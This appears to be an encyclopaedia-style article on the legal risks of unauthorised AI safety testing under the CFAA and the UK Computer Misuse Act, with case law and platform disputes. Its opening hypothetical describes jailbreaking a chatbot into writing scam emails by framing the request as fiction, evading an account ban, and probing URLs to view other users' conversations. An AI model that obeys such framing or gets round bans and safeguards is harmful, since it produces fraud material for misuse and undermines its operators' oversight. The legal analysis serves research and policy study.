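# Unauthorised testing in AI safety research and the law on computer misuse

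## Terms of service, access controls and computer-misuse law

Unauthorised testing means examining a computer system, online platform or AI model without the operator's permission, or by methods the operator has forbidden. Security researchers have done this for decades to find flaws before criminals do. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, now test chatbots and AI agents in the same way. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites.

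Depending on the method, unauthorised testing can breach a contract, bypass a password or amount to a crime. The two most important statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA), its UK counterpart. People disagree about how far a protective purpose excuses a breach. Some compare unauthorised testing with civil disobedience, classically defined as a public, conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. Others see it as ordinary security research that legislators should permit.

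### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account with a commercial chatbot to find out whether the model will write convincing scam emails. This is red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, with or without the owner's permission. The model refuses her plain requests, so she tries jailbreaking, which means getting an AI model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. She presents the request as part of a short story, and the model writes the emails. The company notices the pattern and suspends her account. She opens another with a different email address and continues testing. Then she finds that changing a number in the browser's address bar brings up what looks like another customer's conversation, and she changes it a few more times to make sure.

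Professional norms apply to a researcher before any testing begins. In its code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) asks computing professionals to follow existing rules "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. ACM defines rules as laws, regulations and the policies of organisations to which the professional belongs. This does not obviously cover a chatbot company's terms for its customers, although ACM also asks professionals to respect licence agreements. Principle 2.8, which SFU (Simon Fraser University) reproduces on its course site, is more permissive than either computer-misuse statute, since it says professionals should access computing resources "only when authorized or when compelled by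 the public good". ACM enforces the code among its members in response to complaints, which must normally be filed within 180 days. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing. Researchers who are not members therefore have little to fear from the code, and membership does not protect a researcher from anyone else's rules.

The second kind of rule is the terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use a website, platform or AI model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude models, incorporate its *Usage Policy*. Under that policy, in force in its present form since 12 November 2026, users may not intentionally bypass a product's guardrails, by jailbreaking or otherwise, without the company's prior authorisation, nor may they open a new account to get round a ban. OpenAI's *Terms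 of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". They also forbid extracting output automatically, so a script that sends a thousand test prompts and saves the replies would seem to break them even if every prompt were innocent. The ban on bypassing safeguards also appears in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and in its agreement with business customers. Under terms like these, the researcher broke her contract when she first jailbroke the model and again when she opened the second account.

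The company that wrote the terms enforces them. Anthropic may warn users and throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account, and the user can appeal to its support team. Most disputes with OpenAI go to arbitration, a private and binding procedure, but either side may still ask a court for an injunction to stop unauthorised use of the service. Breach of contract is a civil matter and carries no prison term, but researchers still worry about it. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on accounts from dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, who named contract law far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the CFAA. The study was qualitative, so the ranking is rough.

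The problem would not arise if researchers had permission. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which users working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. These programmes are narrower than a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects researchers from legal action or account bans if they keep to stated conditions.

An access control is a technical barrier, such as a password, that keeps people out of a computer or part of it. Software enforces it, and the only immediate consequence for the user is that the request fails. Access controls often block what a contract prohibits, but the two do not always match. Anthropic states that hitting a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy, while a customer who uses ChatGPT's output to develop a competing model breaches OpenAI's terms without meeting any barrier. In the example,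 the trained refusal limits what the model writes, but it is debatable whether it keeps anyone out of anything. The other customers' conversations should have been behind a barrier but were not.

Finally, the state enforces the criminal statute through police and prosecutors, and the sanctions are fines, imprisonment and a criminal record. The central concept is unauthorised access, which means entering a computer, or part of one, without permission. Good-faith research is testing done solely to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, but a person doing it may type exactly the same thing as an intruder.

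### Why AI safety research meets these laws

Most leading AI models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach them through an account. A researcher cannot buy a copy of such a model and test it on her own computer. She has to send her prompts to those machines, which compute the replies. Every test therefore uses somebody else's computer, under terms written by the company whose model is being tested.

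A researcher who runs a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on her own hardware may still have to respect a licence, but she does not access anyone else's computer. However, her findings may not apply to the commercial products that most of the public uses, which have their own training, filters and monitoring.

Agents can also act on systems that belong to third parties. If a researcher asks an agent to probe a shop's website for weaknesses, she needs the shop's permission. Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorisation, and makes them responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. It allows security research on a user's own systems or within an authorised bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws).

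### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The offence closest to ordinary research is in paragraph (a)(2)(C), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or goes beyond the access they were given, and gets information from a protected computer as a result.

- *Intentional access.* The person must mean to access the computer. The paragraph contains no requirement of an intent to steal, damage or profit.
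- *Lack of authorisation.* One way to satisfy this element is to have no authorisation at all, a phrase that Congress left undefined. The other is to exceed authorised access, which under subsection (e)(6) means using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".
- *A protected computer.* The name suggests a guarded machine, but the definition has nothing to do with security. It covers any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", including computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce. A server that sells chatbot subscriptions over the internet clearly qualifies.
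- *Obtaining information.* Any information will do. Its value matters only to the penalty.

Anyone who chats with a commercial model intentionally accesses a protected computer and obtains information from it. The researcher therefore met these three elements with her first harmless question, and her liability depends entirely on authorisation. While she was jailbreaking the model through a valid account, the company had given her access but objected to how she used it. After the suspension, it had withdrawn that access. She was plainly not meant to read other people's conversations, although no password protected them. American courts have disagreed for years about whether access is unauthorised when someone breaks the terms of service, uses a service after their account is revoked, or opens an unguarded web page.

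Paragraph (a)(5) contains three damage offences, graded by state of mind:

- Under (A), a person knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. No entry into the computer is necessary.
- Under (B), a person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.
- Under (C), the person does the same and causes damage and loss, with no recklessness required. An accident is enough, provided the access itself was intentional and unauthorised.

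Offences (B) and (C) do not cover someone who merely exceeds authorised access. Under the U.S. Code, damage means that data, software, a system or information has lost some of its integrity or become less available. A jailbreak prompt that changes one reply and leaves the model unchanged does not easily fit that definition. Automated testing heavy enough to slow the service for other customers fits better, because it impairs availability.

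Section 1030 sets maximum prison terms, and a separate, general federal rule classifies a crime as a felony if its maximum term is more than one year. Obtaining information is a misdemeanour on a first offence unless the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or obtained information worth more than $5,000. An offence by an academic who publishes her results without payment would normally be a misdemeanour. A paid consultant has more reason to worry about the financial-gain condition, and anyone who copies source code or model weights about the $5,000 threshold.

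A first offence of intentional or reckless damage becomes a felony if it causes any of six harms: losses of at least $5,000 within a year, actual or potential interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, or damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security.

| Offence | Maximum, first offence | Maximum, first offence with an aggravating fact | Maximum after an earlier conviction |
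|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C), obtaining information | 1 year | 5 years (gain, further crime or tort, information worth over $5,000) | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | 1 year | 10 years (one of the six harms) | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | 1 year | 5 years (one of the six harms) | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | 1 year | none | 10 years |

Intentional damage that causes death can bring a life sentence. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same punishments as completed offences. On conviction, the court must also order the offender to forfeit property used in the crime, which could include a researcher's laptop. Subsection (f) exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The statute has no such exemption for researchers, who depend instead on the Department of Justice's policy on whom to charge.

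That policy does not prevent private parties from suing. Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The conduct must involve one of the first five harms in the list, and in a dispute over research the likely one is a loss of at least $5,000. Congress defined loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, so a company can reach the threshold by paying people to investigate, even if the intruder broke nothing. If that loss is the only qualifying harm, the claimant can recover only economic damages.

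The CFAA's wording has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so civil rulings also affect criminal law. The law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court had applied this principle in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, reasoning that ambiguities in the statute should therefore count against liability. If a company persuaded a court to read the CFAA broadly to stop a competitor, that reading would also expand criminal liability for everyone.

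### The Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is shorter and broader. A person commits the offence by making a computer perform any function "with intent to secure access" to programs or data on that machine or another, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The person need not succeed, or have any particular program, data or machine in mind. The Crown Prosecution Service explains in its guidance *Computer Misuse Act* that the computer performing the function can be the defendant's own, so the offence may be complete once the defendant has sent the command. Under the CFAA, by contrast, the completed offence in (a)(2)(C) requires the person to obtain information. Section 1 also has no financial threshold.

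Section 17(2) defines securing access to a program or data as altering or erasing it, copying or moving it, using it, or having it output, for instance on a screen. Running a program counts as using it. Sending a prompt to a chatbot therefore secures access under the statute, just as it satisfies most of the elements under American law, and the remaining question is again whether the access was authorised. Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control "access of the kind in question" and lacks consent from anyone who does.

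The phrase about kinds of access could matter a good deal for AI testing. A prosecutor might say that the company consented to conversation but not to jailbreaking. The defence would answer that the researcher ran the same program through the same text box as every other customer, and that she broke a promise about what to type. The nearest guidance concerns employees. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's summary of *Allison*, the House of Lords held that an employee who looked up accounts she knew were off limits had committed the offence, but that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of her authority. If courts applied that reasoning to customers, a usage policy that names jailbreaking would help the prosecution. It would also bear on whether the researcher knew her access was unauthorised, since recklessness is not enough for section 1.

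The section 1 offence carries a maximum sentence of two years' imprisonment after trial in the Crown Court, with lower limits in the magistrates' courts. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation, or is reckless about doing so, and carries a maximum of ten years.

A good motive is no defence to either offence. British security researchers learned this from the case of Daniel Cuthbert, who gave money on 31 December 2004 through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. The Register (2005) reported that he saw no confirmation page and worried that the site might be a fake set up to collect card details. He typed ../../../ into the address line, which on an unprotected site would have moved him up three directories. This set off an intrusion detection system at the telecommunications company BT, which called the police. A BT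 witness agreed that the attempt could not have affected the server, and the Crown accepted that Cuthbert had no malicious motive.

The judge convicted him of attempted unauthorised access. iTnews, in *The Cuthbert conviction*, quoted his reason: "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence." Cuthbert had at first lied to the police, which did not help his case. According to iTnews' *Hacker found guilty of probing tsunami website*, the judge expressed "some considerable regret", fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs, and Cuthbert said outside the court that he had no career left. A magistrates' court ruling does not bind other courts, but this one is hard to fault on the text of the Act. Under section 1, the offence depends on what the defendant intended to access and whether he knew he lacked permission, not on his motive. The Act also has no statutory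 defence (a defence written into the law) for good-faith research, although campaigners have long asked for one.

Motive does count at sentencing. In 2011 Glen Mangham broke into Facebook's systems through a server that hosted puzzles for job applicants, and copied part of the company's source code. He had earlier reported flaws to Yahoo, which paid him a small sum, and he presented himself as an ethical hacker. The trial judge did not believe him, partly because he had reported nothing to Facebook, and sentenced him to eight months. In *Regina v Glen Steven Mangham* (2012), the Court of Appeal accepted that finding but reduced the sentence to four months, stressing that he had not shared the code or made money from it. The court listed motive and benefit among the factors relevant to sentence, and revenge as a serious aggravating factor. Facebook recovered everything he took but put its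 direct costs at $200,000, which would have been forty times the $5,000 loss threshold in an American civil suit. The court did not treat the cost of remediation as a determining factor.

American prosecutors had also considered the case, but the Department of Justice wrote to the trial judge that it would leave the prosecution to the British. Jurisdiction is likely to overlap in the same way in AI testing, because section 1 of the CMA applies if either the accused or the target computer is in the United Kingdom, and the CFAA covers protected computers wherever the accused is. A researcher in London who tests a chatbot on servers in Virginia has to consider both statutes.

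## Court rulings on what counts as unauthorised access

Congress did not define "without authorization" in the CFAA, so American judges have had to work out its meaning case by case. A federal case begins in a district court, and the loser can appeal to a regional appeals court, called a circuit, whose rulings bind only the district courts in its region. The Supreme Court can settle a point for the whole country, but it did not rule on the scope of the CFAA until 2021. Of the five cases that matter most to researchers, one involved academics, one a pair of hackers, one a police sergeant, and two involved companies that collected data from social networks.

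### United States v. Auernheimer

In 2010 AT&T was the only company selling mobile data for Apple's new iPad in the United States. Customers registered on its website with an email address and a password. To save them typing when they logged in, AT&T's servers filled in the email address automatically. Every iPad's SIM card has a unique number of 19 or 20 digits. When a server recognised a registered customer's number, it sent the customer's browser to a web address containing that number, which opened the login page with the email address filled in.

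According to Judge Chagares's account in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), Daniel Spitler came across the feature while trying to register a SIM card he had bought for another device. AT&T's servers admitted only browsers that identified themselves as iPad browsers, so he changed how his own browser identified itself. He then changed one digit of the number in the web address and saw somebody else's email address. With help from Andrew Auernheimer, whom he knew only from chat rooms, he refined a program that repeated this process and saved the results. It collected 114,000 email addresses in about three days. Auernheimer wrote to journalists while the program was still running, and gave the list to a reporter at Gawker, which published a few redacted examples. AT&T heard about the flaw from journalists and fixed it immediately.

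Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and with conspiracy to violate paragraph (a)(2)(C) of the CFAA. They made the CFAA charge a felony by alleging that he had acted to further a breach of New Jersey's computer crime law. A jury convicted him on both counts, and the district court sentenced him to 41 months. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, threw out the conviction in April 2014. ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'* reported that he was released from prison the same day.

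The court freed Auernheimer because he had been tried in New Jersey, and the Constitution requires a trial to take place where the crime was committed. The judges held that the offence consists of two acts, accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and that neither had happened in New Jersey. Spitler was in San Francisco, Auernheimer in Arkansas, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. About 4,500 of the email addresses belonged to New Jersey residents, but Congress did not define the offence by its effects on the people whose information is taken. The court added that the crime is complete even if the offender never looks at the information and destroys it at once. Promptly deleting the data limits the harm, but it is not a defence for a researcher whose access was unauthorised.

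The court never decided whether Auernheimer's access was unauthorised. In a footnote, Chagares observed that the trial had produced no evidence that the program breached a password gate or other code-based barrier, and that it "simply accessed the publicly facing portion of the login screen". Defence lawyers like this footnote, but it concerned New Jersey's statute, which a state court had read as requiring such a barrier, and the judges said they did not need to decide whether the program had breached one. A prosecutor could reply that AT&T's servers checked the type of browser and a long number that AT&T expected only the customer's own device to send. It is hard to call either check a barrier, since a browser's type can be faked and the numbers could be guessed. Still, a jury had convicted Auernheimer on these facts, and no higher court has said that it misunderstood the CFAA.

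### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends. If a user clicked a button to take part, Power used that person's Facebook account to advertise the offer, and Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 promotional emails. On 1 December Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter. It also tried to get Power to join its programme for outside developers, but Power resisted. Facebook then blocked Power's IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), and Power switched to other addresses.

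In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after reading the company's cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was sufficient permission, so its access was not unauthorised. The court drew two rules from its earlier cases. First, a person is liable if she has no permission to access a computer or if the owner has explicitly revoked it, and after revocation neither technical tricks nor a third party's help will excuse her. Second, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability "without more".

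The judges explained the effect of revocation by comparing it to a bank's ban on a visitor. A man has a friend's key and permission to take jewellery from her safe deposit box, but he arrives with a shotgun and the bank bans him. He cannot then use the key to go back in, because he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. Likewise, Power needed consent both from Facebook's users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The rule does not require the platform to have a good reason for objecting, although the shotgun makes the bank's decision look more obviously reasonable than Facebook's. In research where volunteers share what they see on a platform, their consent may therefore stop being sufficient when the platform objects.

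Power's own statements made the case easy. It admitted taking data without Facebook's permission, and soon after Facebook's letter its chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that the company should prepare for Facebook to try to block it. The court said that getting round an IP block would not by itself be enough to make access unauthorised, since a blocked user may not know of the block or may think a roommate caused it. The letter mentioned Facebook's terms of use, but it mattered because it told Power plainly that it was no longer welcome. The judges also noted, but did not resolve, the problem that a company could write terms under which any breach automatically revokes the user's permission.

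Facebook met the $5,000 loss threshold by counting the hours its employees spent analysing and responding to Power's campaign. The Ninth Circuit threw out the district court's original award, which had included more than $3 million in statutory damages, and told the lower court to count only the period after the letter. An update to Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) reports that the new award was almost $80,000, with a permanent injunction, and that the appeals court affirmed both in 2019. Vachani was personally liable because he had directed the campaign, so a lead researcher who continues after such a letter could be sued along with her university. The principle also extends to criminal cases. The judges called their analysis consistent with *United States v. Nosal*, and Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Holds That Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease* notes that the same court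 had affirmed a criminal conviction under the CFAA in that case in July 2016.

### Sandvig v. Barr

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether the algorithms of hiring websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on sites including LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, then compare how each site ranked the candidates. They acknowledged that this would break terms of service against false information or fake accounts. To limit the harm, they intended to state in each profile and posting that it was not real, and to pay any fees the sites charged. They had funding and the approval of an ethics board.

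Before starting, they sued the government in 2016 with two other academics and a journalism non-profit. They argued that the CFAA would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if it made such research a crime. The government replied that they faced no credible threat of prosecution. The head of the Department of Justice's computer crime section said he did not expect a prosecution, but testified that one was not "impossible", even where the harm was trivial. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges. Judge John Bates found the threat credible enough for the case to proceed.

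*Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the ACLU of D.C., the civil liberties group that represented the researchers, records that in 2018 Bates thought the CFAA prohibited the fictitious accounts, though not most of the other planned research. Two years later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr*, he held that it did not prohibit the accounts either. He divided the internet into public areas, where nobody needs authorisation, and private areas, where the owner requires permission. A person accesses a computer without authorisation only if she bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password that makes her show she has rights to the information. Bates took this test from Orin Kerr, a law professor who had argued Auernheimer's appeal. If a site gives an account to anyone who asks, a researcher who signs up and logs in with her own password has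 not bypassed a gate, even if the name on the account is invented.

The government had argued that a homepage notice making further access conditional on a single term of service would be a sufficient barrier. Bates disagreed, partly because terms are long, dense and easily changed, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. Treating a breach of them as a crime would also let companies write criminal law, "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The rule of lenity requires courts to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. A narrow reading also meant he did not have to decide whether a broad one would violate the First Amendment.

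Of the five rulings, *Sandvig* most resembles the situation of AI safety researchers who test commercial products, but it carries little legal weight. A district court's opinion does not bind other judges, and because Bates dismissed the case as moot, the researchers won an interpretation of the statute but no injunction against prosecution. Bates said that breaking terms of service could still have civil consequences. He also left open the cases of a researcher who uses false or borrowed business details to get past an identity check, as Wilson seems to have done once on CareerBuilder, and of a researcher who receives a cease-and-desist letter.

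### Van Buren v. United States

By 2020 federal appeals courts disagreed about employees who used a work computer for a forbidden purpose. Some held that these employees exceeded their authorised access, while others held that the CFAA covered only people who accessed files they had no right to access. The Supreme Court resolved this in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who searched a law-enforcement database for licence plate information in return for money. His login was valid, but his department's policy allowed him to use the database only for law-enforcement purposes.

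The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) shows how much the case depended on the word "so" in the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorised access, which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances, and that Van Buren was therefore not entitled to obtain the records in the way and for the purpose he did. Van Buren argued that it referred to the method just mentioned, using a computer one has permission to access. On his reading, an officer who may call up a record at a terminal is entitled to obtain it that way, whatever his reasons. Justice Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, adopted Van Buren's reading and objected that under the government's, any limit would count wherever it was found, including in a private agreement.

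The Court described the resulting test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a computer system, or particular areas within it. An employee who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X does not violate the CFAA by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but she may violate it by opening Folder X. The test applies both to outsiders who have no permission and to insiders who exceed theirs.

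Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. In his view, people are entitled to do something only if they have a right to do it, and rights depend on circumstances, as they long have in property law. The ABA Journal quotes his example of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. This is close to how people ordinarily think about permission, and it seems to fit Van Buren's conduct well, but it would also cover many other people. Barrett noted a warning that the government's reading would make criminals of people who embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook. Wilson and Mislove would have been in much the same position for using fictitious job seekers.

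In footnote 8, the majority left open the important question of whether a gate must be technological or can also be a contract or policy. Kerr wrote in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that this puzzled him at first, since the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. Footnote 9 made it more puzzling, because there the Court seemed to favour authentication, a check on whether a user's credentials let her through.

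The Congressional Research Service set out three ways to understand footnote 8:

- A written rule might count if it closes off an area completely. An employee who plays solitaire against a policy that reserves computers for business would commit no offence, but one whose employer bans all access to the games folder might, even with no password on the folder.
- The test might be mainly technological, with written rules helping to show what a barrier means. If a company shares a password and has a policy allowing people to use it, typing that password is hardly a break-in.
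- The footnote might make room for earlier decisions, such as *Power Ventures*, in which a letter ended a person's permission.

Kerr's own interpretation resembles the second of these. He thinks the Court left lower courts to separate real barriers from speed bumps, partly by considering what people generally understand to be private. He had urged the justices to adopt a code-based test, so he was not neutral, but he conceded that they had not fully done so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed to a passage that weakens the solitaire theory. The government had argued that a ban on using a database for private purposes differs from a ban on using its information for private purposes, and the Court refused to let liability depend on such phrasing. EFF concluded that companies will not easily turn a condition on use into a gate by clever drafting. *The Computer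 Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay by someone who uses contested research methods and teaches them to students, acknowledges that the uncertainty worries researchers but expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their workers based on LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. It collected the data by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter saying that hiQ had broken its user agreement and that further access would violate the CFAA. hiQ went to court first and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the order in 2019, the Supreme Court sent the case back for another look after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*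 (2022), affirmed it again.

The Ninth Circuit sorted computers into three groups: those open to the general public, those that require authorisation the user has, and those that require authorisation the user lacks. In the language of *Van Buren*, the gates are up for the second group and down for the third. The court reasoned that a computer hosting public web pages has no gates, so the idea of access "without authorization" does not apply to it. People would ordinarily describe blocking one visitor from a site open to everyone as a ban rather than a lack of authorisation.

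hiQ could ignore LinkedIn's letter because it copied pages that LinkedIn showed to everyone. Power could not ignore Facebook's, because Facebook required people to register before they used its site and Power went in through their accounts. The two decisions are therefore consistent, but *Power Ventures* is firmer because it was a final ruling on liability. In *hiQ* the court considered only a temporary order, and because hiQ faced going out of business, it had to show only "serious questions" about whether LinkedIn could rely on the CFAA. Citing the case as establishing a right to scrape therefore overstates it.

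hiQ also lost in the end on another ground. According to the encyclopaedia entry *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the district court ruled in November 2022 that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two sides then settled. In both rulings the conduct was the same, and it could be a breach of contract whether or not it was a federal offence. Researchers who test platforms should expect companies to rely on their contracts when the CFAA fails them.

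### What follows for researchers

After these rulings, a breach of terms alone is unlikely to be a federal crime. The Ninth Circuit said so directly in *Power Ventures*, Bates applied the same view to academic research in *Sandvig*, and the Supreme Court rejected the strongest argument on the other side in *Van Buren*. This probably protects a researcher who sends forbidden prompts through her own valid account, although AI models raise further difficulties. Footnote 8 of *Van Buren* leaves a small risk where the terms put a whole area of a service off limits. In an older case discussed in *Sandvig*, the First Circuit suggested that a website could forbid access simply by saying so, without requiring a password. It is doubtful whether that suggestion survives *Van Buren*, but the Supreme Court did not expressly reject it.

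Guessing a password, borrowing one without permission, or exploiting a flaw to skip the login page would count as unauthorised access under every version of the gates test, including Kerr's. A researcher's good intentions do not change this, because *Van Buren* made the user's purpose irrelevant. That rule protected the corrupt policeman in the case only because he was allowed to use the database he searched.

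Pages that have no password but that their owner never meant to publish fall between these cases. Auernheimer accessed such pages, as does a researcher who changes a number in a chatbot's web address and finds another customer's conversation. *hiQ* supports her defence, since the page had no password. But LinkedIn had chosen to make its members' profiles visible, and a court might say that a private conversation exposed by mistake is not public in that sense. The sensible course is to stop at the first such page and report it, because each further page is harder to explain as an accident. She would have even less protection in a British court, as Daniel Cuthbert's conviction showed.

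Continuing after an explicit revocation remains risky. For services that require a login, *Power Ventures* is still the law in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. A personal letter is the clearest form of revocation. Whether an automatic account suspension counts is more debatable, because the *Power Ventures* court did not decide what happens when boilerplate terms revoke permission. Even so, if a researcher knows why the company suspended her and opens a second account under another email address, her conduct looks much like Power's when it changed its IP addresses. She would be safer asking for permission or taking legal advice before continuing.

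Courts disagree about pages open to everyone. *hiQ* suggests that a letter forbidding access does not make visits to such pages unauthorised. In a 2013 dispute over listings copied from Craigslist, a California district court noted that Congress had limited other parts of the CFAA to nonpublic information, but not paragraph (a)(2)(C). In *Sandvig*, Bates thought a letter might make later visits to a public site unauthorised, but he did not decide the question. Judges outside the Ninth Circuit are free to choose between these views.

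In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned an injunction that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity. A district court had granted the injunction in March, relying on the difference between a user's consent and the platform's, as the JOLT Digest explained. The appeals court ruled on who had accessed Amazon's computers and, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out, did not decide whether the access was unauthorised. It therefore did not revisit revocation, and *Power Ventures* still stands.

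ZwillGen also noted that the court did not say whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss. The Ninth Circuit's decisions on loss are hard to reconcile. In *Power Ventures*, the hours that employees spent investigating were enough. In *hiQ*, the court described the civil remedy as requiring technological harm, such as corrupted files. If judges take that literally, a company would struggle to bring a CFAA claim against a researcher who left its systems intact, however much it had spent investigating, though a prosecutor would not face this obstacle.

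## Two studies that broke platform rules: the NYU Ad Observatory and the Zurich experiment on Reddit

Platforms mostly respond to unwelcome research by closing accounts and sending legal letters, because breaking their terms is unlikely, by itself, to be a crime in the United States. Facebook did this to researchers at New York University (NYU) in 2020 and 2021, and Reddit did it to researchers at the University of Zurich in 2025. Both teams were studying how people can be influenced online, and both went ahead knowing that the platform's rules prohibited their work. Many academics and politicians defended the NYU team, but hardly any experts on internet research defended the Zurich team.

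### The NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook shows different ads to different users, so an outsider cannot easily see what a political campaign is telling a particular group of voters. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at NYU, and Damon McCoy, a professor there, asked volunteers to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with the "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel, which describes how the advertiser chose its audience. The researchers published the results in a searchable database, the Ad Observatory.

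Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's side in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021). Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, that it would violate the terms of service. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop collecting data. The deadline passed on 30 November, after the presidential election, and the two sides kept talking. In early August 2021 Facebook disabled the project's accounts, apps and pages, along with the accounts of the people who ran it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that represented Edelson and McCoy, reported that Facebook also disabled a lead engineer's account.

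Facebook justified the suspensions on privacy grounds. According to Clark, the extension evaded the company's detection systems and collected usernames, profile links and targeting information, some of it not public. It also gathered data about Facebook users who had not installed it or consented. Clark added that the company was acting in line with the privacy programme required by its order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A Facebook spokesman quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* recalled that the company had paid the FTC $5 billion after a developer scraped data under the guise of research. This was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users through an academic's app.

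The FTC rejected this use of its order within days. On 5 August, Samuel Levine, the acting director of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the suspensions, as Facebook had since acknowledged. His letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), added that the order did not stop Facebook "from creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". Levine said he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. He did not order it to restore the accounts, and said that settling individual disputes of this kind was not the agency's role.

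Facebook's privacy argument was weaker than it sounded, but it had some basis. The users who had not consented were advertisers, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, and Facebook already published their ads in its own archive. *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (Vincent, 2021) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". However, an extension that can read a Facebook page can in principle read posts by the volunteer's friends, and Facebook has to trust that the extension's makers have not programmed it to do so. An independent audit like Mozilla's is a reasonable answer to that worry.

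Facebook also offered the researchers data on the targeting of ads in the 2020 election through its research platform, but they declined. Clark wrote that this data was more comprehensive than what they had scraped. It might well have been better for studying how campaigns target voters, but it would have been much less useful for checking Facebook itself, because an archive compiled by the company would omit political ads that the company had failed to recognise as political.

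Facebook's letter resembled the one it had sent to Power Ventures in 2008, so the researchers had some reason to fear the CFAA as well as a ban. They would have had a better defence than Power Ventures. Their extension worked inside the volunteer's browser on pages that Facebook had already delivered, so the researchers arguably never accessed Facebook's computers. No court considered the point, because Facebook closed the researchers' accounts instead of suing.

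### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

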